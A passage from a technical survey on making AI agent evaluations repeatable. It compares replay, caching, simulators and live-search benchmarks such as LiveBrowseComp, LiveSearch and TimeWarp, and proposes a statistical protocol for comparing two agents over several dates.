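A replay can also pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. In one case, Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in two setups that had both reproduced the original run's printed output, databases and verdict. Both returned the same success message, but their databases no longer matched because their code generators were at different points and produced different codes. Setting both generators to the same value removed the difference.

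Login tokens caused a more practical difference in the same run. With the generator reset before every step, all 20 logins produced the same token, whereas with the declared settings each login produced a new one. When the researchers logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first, the apps refused it in one setup and accepted it in the other, where the database gained one playlist row. Anyone who resumes a failed run to test a correction could mistake such a difference for an effect of the correction.

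The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one agent. A check of 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, found no discrepancies, so the problem may be less common elsewhere.

### Testing a correction with partial replay

Recorded runs are also useful for checking whether a software change prevents an earlier failure. Chronicle, a system by Chawla and Koul (2026), records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. It can then replay some steps from the record and run others live with new code.

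In one Chronicle example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 of shares, but the agent asks the tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then adds a limit to the tool. Chronicle replays the model's mistaken request exactly but runs the new tool live, so the test shows whether the limit blocks the trade. If Chronicle also replayed the tool's old result, the sale would appear to go through even if the limit would have blocked it.

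Chawla and Koul tested this on six such incidents. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as reversing a comparison, and checked which ones the tests detected. Partial replay detected 51, and replaying every step detected none. Of the 141 changes that partial replay missed, 110 made no difference with the recorded input, 31 altered only details that the test ignored, and none allowed the unsafe action. But a recording contains only one input, so a limit that blocks the recorded trade might still fail on another.

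Full replay in Chronicle made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times, but the six agents used simulated models and took only three steps each. Chronicle looks up a stored result by the step's name and position, such as the second call to a tool. It stops if the number of calls changes but does not detect a change in their order. A developer must also mark every step that can vary. If a marked step reads a clock or a database, its recorded output may no longer fit the rest of the run.

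### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Exact repeatability | New actions | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cache, live tool on a miss | Only for stored calls | The live tool responds | Real results that age; wrong if the agent has changed the state | Live calls on every miss |
| Cache with call history and snapshots | Only for stored sequences | The tool runs in a copy of the sandbox | High if results depend only on the sandbox | Memory and storage |
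| Strict replay | Complete for the tools | Error | Real results, but artificial errors | New recordings as tasks age |
| Language-model simulator | Only with a fixed model and repeatable serving | Almost any call gets a response | Plausible format, possibly false facts, few failures | A model call for each tool call |
| Partial replay | Complete for the replayed steps | Only the chosen steps can run new code | Real inputs from one past run | Marking and recording each step |

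No method gives both exact repeatability and true results for every new action, because nobody can know what a live service would have returned to a call that nobody made. The best choice depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to reproduce one failure needs few new actions and can use replay. A benchmark that compares very different agents needs broad coverage, and strict replay may underrate agents that find new solutions. Simulators provide that coverage but are a poor choice when the task is to find out whether something is true.

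### One stored result for every attempt

A cache can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose again that a search returns an essential page 80% of the time, and that the agent solves the task whenever it gets the page. With live search, the agent succeeds in 80% of single attempts, but it succeeds in three attempts out of three only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time. If a cache stores the first result and returns it in every attempt, the agent solves about 80% of the tasks every time and fails the rest every time. Its pass@1 is the same on average, but its pass^3 rises from 51% to about 80%.

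Repeated runs then also make the score look more precise than it is. With 100 such tasks and ten live attempts at each, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With one stored result per task, all ten runs give the same score, but its standard error is 4 points because it depends on 100 random results instead of 1,000.

DynamicMCPBench counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed, which lowers the strongest models' scores by 7 to 8 points compared with single attempts. The tools give the same results each time, so this gap comes from the models' own randomness. The gap would probably be larger with live tools.

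During training, a cached error can teach an agent that retrying is useless. If a live search fails at random 5% of the time, a retry nearly always works, but a simple cache that has stored the error returns it every time. TVCACHE normally avoids this because a repeated call has a longer history and so a different key. The problem remains if a developer has marked the search as a tool that changes nothing. Leaving errors out of the cache solves it, but every rollout still sees the same ranking of the same pages, which is a milder problem. *MTA-Agent* (2026), for example, describes a static cache of web and image searches, partly collected from early rollouts, for use throughout reinforcement learning.

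Trainers could keep some of the variation by storing several results for each call and choosing between them at random. If they also recorded the random choices, they could repeat the run with the same results. This would require more live calls at the start, and the stored results would still reflect the web at the time of recording. To find out whether the variation matters, they could train one agent with a single stored result per call and another with several, then test both on live tools. TVCACHE's matching reward curves don't show whether it matters, because most of its tools give the same result whenever the state is the same, so caching removed little variation.

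## The case for keeping tools live, and how to control such tests

Frozen corpora, caches and replay make tests repeatable by removing change, but deployed agents work on a web that changes. A user may ask for yesterday's closing price, or send the agent to a shop that has just redesigned its checkout. Supporters of live tests argue that a test without such changes measures a different skill. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, surveyed users and found that a large share of their questions require up-to-date information. Others object that live tests mix the agent's ability with the state of the web. Shen and colleagues point to reports that evaluations often fail because sites block the agent or time out, not because the model is weak.

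Facts, search results and page layouts change independently, and a test can freeze some of them while leaving the others live. Evidence that one kind of change matters therefore doesn't show that a test must include every kind.

### LiveBrowseComp: questions about recent facts

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each based on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The benchmark excludes widely reported events, which models may learn about quickly, and figures that keep changing, such as box-office totals. It also excludes any question that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes, or that older pages could answer.

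Without tools, every model scored below 2%. On BrowseComp, models had answered 20% to 45% of the questions without tools in at least one of four attempts. With live search and the same harness, scores were much lower on the new questions. These are six of the 11 models:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
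| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 29 points. People searching the web solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem harder in general. The most likely explanation is that models can no longer start from a remembered answer and use search to confirm it. But the number of BrowseComp questions a model answered from memory does not predict its drop well. MiniMax M2.5 answered almost twice as many as GLM 5.1 did, yet its score fell slightly less.

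The paper also concludes that older benchmarks do not reliably predict how models rank on live search. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and a similar Chinese benchmark. Most of that difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The published scores give a correlation of 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it, so BrowseComp predicted the LiveBrowseComp ranking of the other ten models well.

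### Old questions or frozen tools?

Agents had live search for both sets of questions, so the lower scores show a weakness in old questions, not in frozen tools. The experiment did not test the new questions with a frozen corpus. A tester could write questions about recent facts and save the relevant pages immediately, much as RetroSearch did for its tasks. Models could then answer few of the questions from memory, and every agent would search the same pages. Newer models trained on those facts could answer from memory, but that will also happen with the 335 questions that use live search.

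A frozen corpus also helped the researchers diagnose the problem. They removed every document that supported an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, which nobody could do on the live web. Without tools, six models had correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the remaining documents, the figure fell to 6.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. The instructions may also have contributed to the drop. Models without tools had to commit to a best guess, while those with search had to cross-check sources, so they may have dropped correct guesses out of caution when they could not confirm them.

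Old questions can be replaced with new ones, but these are expensive to write by hand. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with language-model agents that search for facts from after 1 January 2026 and turn them into questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% correctly with tools and 9.0% without. However, people checked a sample of 400 questions and their evidence, and only 87.8% passed every check. Each refresh also replaces questions, so new scores are comparable with old ones only if someone reruns the earlier agents on the new questions.

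### The opposite proposal: stable services for agents

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang argue that companies should build stable services for agents instead of expecting agents to cope with unstable ones. Their main argument concerns long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $\delta$ and the steps are independent, a task with $k$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = \delta^k$$

An agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery, would succeed 53% of the time with $\delta = 0.9$ and 26% with $\delta = 0.8$.

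The arithmetic is right, but $\delta$ measures whether a response is correct, not whether it is repeatable. A search service that shuffles five suitable suppliers on every call can still have a $\delta$ of 1. The formula therefore supports making tools correct, and it supports making them repeatable only to the extent that this makes them more correct.

The formula also leaves out recovery. Ding and Wang give a second formula for agents that retry. With two attempts per step, the success rate of each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and that of the six-step task rises to 94%. They argue that time, cost and rate limits leave little room for retries. They also promise to withdraw their position if deployed agents complete more than 90% of tasks with at least eight steps on today's commercial interfaces, where they predict less than 50% even with generous retries. But by their own formula, two attempts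 per step would give $0.99^8$, or 92%, for eight steps. Retries work only if the agent notices the error and the next result can be different, so they are useless when a service repeats the same error every time, even though such a service is perfectly repeatable.

No experiment has tested the formula directly. Ding and Wang propose doing so by replacing correct tool results in τ-bench with plausible wrong ones at five fixed rates. The closest existing evidence is the TravelPlanner experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a 5% rate of visible errors during training did little harm because agents could often recover. Silent errors might do damage closer to what the formula predicts.

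Ding and Wang's proposal would reduce short-term variation, but even its stable services would keep changing, since the definition permits declared drift and an agent buying supplies still needs today's price. Agents would therefore still need tests with current facts. Ding and Wang would keep shuffled, personalised results for human visitors, and they acknowledge that a fixed ranking for agents could favour established sellers over new ones. Until stable services are common, a test on perfectly stable tools will probably overestimate how well an agent does in use.

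### LiveSearch: recomputing the correct answer

If the facts change during a test, the answer key has to change with them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSearch*, do this for financial questions by storing a short program with each question instead of an answer. For a question about a company's latest closing price, it works as follows:

1. The wording stays fixed and contains no absolute date. It refers to "the most recent trading day" or a similar period.
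2. Each day, the program requests the company's prices from a professional data service. Only the date settings in the request change.
3. A fixed rule picks the newest row, takes the closing price from it and formats the number.
4. The system saves the result in a dated answer file, which it never alters.
5. The agent looks for the answer with ordinary web search and page fetching, without access to the data service.
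6. A language model compares the agent's answer with that day's file, using a matching rule that sets how closely numbers must agree.

The daily update doesn't use a language model, so errors in the answer key can come only from the program or the data service. Two agents' scores are comparable if the agents answered the same questions with the same dated file.

Between 14 and 16 September 2026, the correct answer changed for 76 of 109 questions (70%). Copying the previous day's answers would have given 66 wrong answers on the first day and 68 on the next. A leaked answer file is therefore of little use after a day, except for questions about interest rates and other slow-moving figures, which hardly changed.

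The researchers also compared three models on 85 questions on 14 and 16 September:

| Model | Correct on 14 September | Correct on 16 September | Became wrong | Became right | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 | 22 |

The scores changed by at most three questions, but 19 to 22 verdicts changed for each model. Some of these verdict changes come from the models' own randomness, since each model ran only once per date. If the models varied between attempts as much as GPT-5 did on FRAMES, about 15 verdicts would change even with identical tools and answers.

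On the 29 questions whose correct answer was the same on both dates, the three models lost six, three and five questions and gained none. Randomness should produce gains as well as losses, so something the models shared, such as a page that had become unavailable, may have made a few questions harder. On the 56 questions with new answers, the models together gained nine. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Several runs on each date would show whether either change was more than random variation.

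This method needs a reliable database that defines its terms exactly. Some agents took a yield of 1.247% for two-year Chinese government bonds from a website that collects such figures, while the official value was 1.2439%. Others used a different method to adjust share prices for past splits. These answers counted as wrong because they did not match the definition in the program, even though the agents had found current figures. The data service is also proprietary, so outsiders can score agents with the dated files but cannot rerun the programs freely.

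### LiveResearchBench: tasks without a fixed answer

Many research tasks have no single answer that a program could look up. LiveResearchBench contains 100 such tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours to develop. One task is to write a report on the history of artistic styles "up to the present", and the tester replaces a placeholder after that phrase with the date of the test.

Wang and colleagues grade each report without a reference report. For a task about the American market for business AI services, one checklist item asks whether the report gives the size of the market in 2024 and 2025. The grader can check this without having the correct figures, so the item does not go out of date. Separate checks count contradictions and unsupported claims, compare statements with the pages they cite, and compare the depth of two reports side by side. The final score is the average of the scores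 from two language models. The researchers rejected a single rating from 0 to 10 because it agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. The graders tended to stop checking for errors after judging a report good overall.

The checklist stays valid because it does not test whether the figure is correct. A report could give an old market size, cite an old page that supports it, and pass both checks. The checklist also cannot cover a major development that happens after it is written. This method is therefore better for judging whether a report is complete and well supported than whether it is up to date.

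### Making change a controlled variable

On the live web, the experimenter cannot choose what changes or repeat a change for a second agent. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) solves this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces that imitate different periods of web design. The articles, products and 231 task goals are the same in every version, so differences in an agent's average score between versions come from the interface or from chance.

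The vision model Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the version of the page, when it worked from screenshots with numbered elements. The code behind a page had changed less than its appearance, and when the model read the page as text, its scores on the best and worst versions were only 7 to 8 points apart. Chance could account for much of that gap, since each score comes from 103 test tasks with three attempts at each.

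The training results are stronger evidence against testing on one fixed site. These are the success rates of a text model, Qwen-3 4B:

| Training | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 cut the success rate on version 5 almost in half, but a tester who used only version 1 would conclude that the training had helped slightly or done nothing. Training on five versions helped on all of them and on the sixth, which the model had never seen. The five-version training also used more examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

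In TimeWarp, people corrected a general plan for each task once, and a stronger agent then carried out the plan on every version. This produced examples for several versions with little human work. The experiments used only small open models, and the designs differ more from one period to the next than most websites change in a year. TimeWarp also leaves out changes in facts and search rankings.

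Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, study agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. The agents learn on one version of GitLab, Magento or WordPress and then attempt the same 355 tasks on another version or theme of the same system. The goals, the objects involved, the available functions and the grading stay the same. On both versions, the researchers also alter the page structure or add pop-ups that block the agent's clicks. These are the success rates of one method, ASI:

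| Site | No further change | Altered page structure | Blocking pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 53.65% | 48.80% | 24.43% |
| New version or theme | 41.84% | 33.19% | 15.79% |

Across all four methods and both versions of the sites, success averaged 41.0% without further changes, 35.2% with altered pages and 18.7% with pop-ups. The pop-ups did more harm than the redesigns, but the researchers chose how often the pop-ups appeared, so the result does not show how much success would fall on an ordinary site. ASI's success fell 38 points from the best condition to the worst, and broken skills cannot explain most of that fall. ASI made only 0.18 skill calls per task on the original site, so more than half of the loss must come from tasks in which it had not used a skill.

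A tester can use controlled changes to find out whether an agent copes with a particular change, and live tests to find out how it performs with the mixture of changes that happens to occur.

### A protocol for comparing two agents on live search

Suppose a tester wants to compare agents A and B on 165 recently written questions. If single runs vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, as the GAIA data suggest, a 2-point difference calls for about 16 runs of each agent. The tester must also decide how to spread them over time. With $D$ dates and $m$ runs of each agent per date, the standard error of the difference is

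$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{Dm} + \frac{\tau^2}{D}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across dates, of the true gap between the agents. Nobody has published a value of $\tau$ for live search. If it is 1 point, the 16 runs give these errors:

| Dates | Runs of each agent per date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.22 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0.87 points |
| 8 | 2 | 0.79 points |
| 16 | 1 | 0.75 points |

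Eight dates are nearly as good as sixteen, and two runs per date let the tester estimate how much of the variation comes from the date. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Before the first run, fix the questions, prompts, harness, model versions, time limits and search settings, including the market and the number of results. Give each agent its own account with the same rate limit, and do not let the agents share a cache.
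2. Choose eight dates about a week apart, and vary the weekday and the hour.
3. On each date, check the reference answers before running any agent. Correct outdated answers for both agents, and drop a question for both if it no longer has an answer.
4. Run A and B on each question one straight after the other, in random order. Repeat the whole set later that day.
5. Before and after each set, send the same 50 searches without an agent and save the results, to measure short-term variation within each day and drift between weeks.
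6. Log every call with its time, arguments, full result, delay, retries and the service that answered. The log can go into a rollout card, and it also shows whether an agent found a page with the benchmark's answers.

The tester also needs a written rule for failed calls. One reasonable rule is to retry a failed call after 5 seconds and again after 20, then give the agent the error message, let it continue, and score its final answer as usual. CAPTCHAs and blocked pages count as ordinary errors, because deployed agents encounter them too. If a separate test search also fails, the service is probably down, so the tester pauses the runs and later repeats the interrupted question with both agents. Repeating it only for the interrupted agent would give that agent an extra chance.

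Testers have to set the rule for handling outages before they see the results. LiveSearch left 15 September out of its comparison because the page-fetching tool was down that day. That is a sound reason, but a tester who decides such cases afterwards may be tempted to drop a day on which the preferred agent did badly. Publishing a second score that counts interrupted attempts as failures is also useful, because repeating the interrupted questions hides the disadvantage of an agent that makes many calls and so runs into more outages.

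The tester calculates A's lead on each date and treats the eight leads as the data. Suppose they are 4.5, 1.0, 3.0, −1.5, 2.5, 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. The average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 2.2, which gives a standard error of 0.77. With only eight values, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. A is probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

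The same numbers give a rough estimate of $\tau$. Run-to-run noise alone would make the daily leads vary with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The observed standard deviation is 2.2 points, which leaves about 0.8 points for real changes in the lead from date to date, though eight dates are too few to rule out zero.
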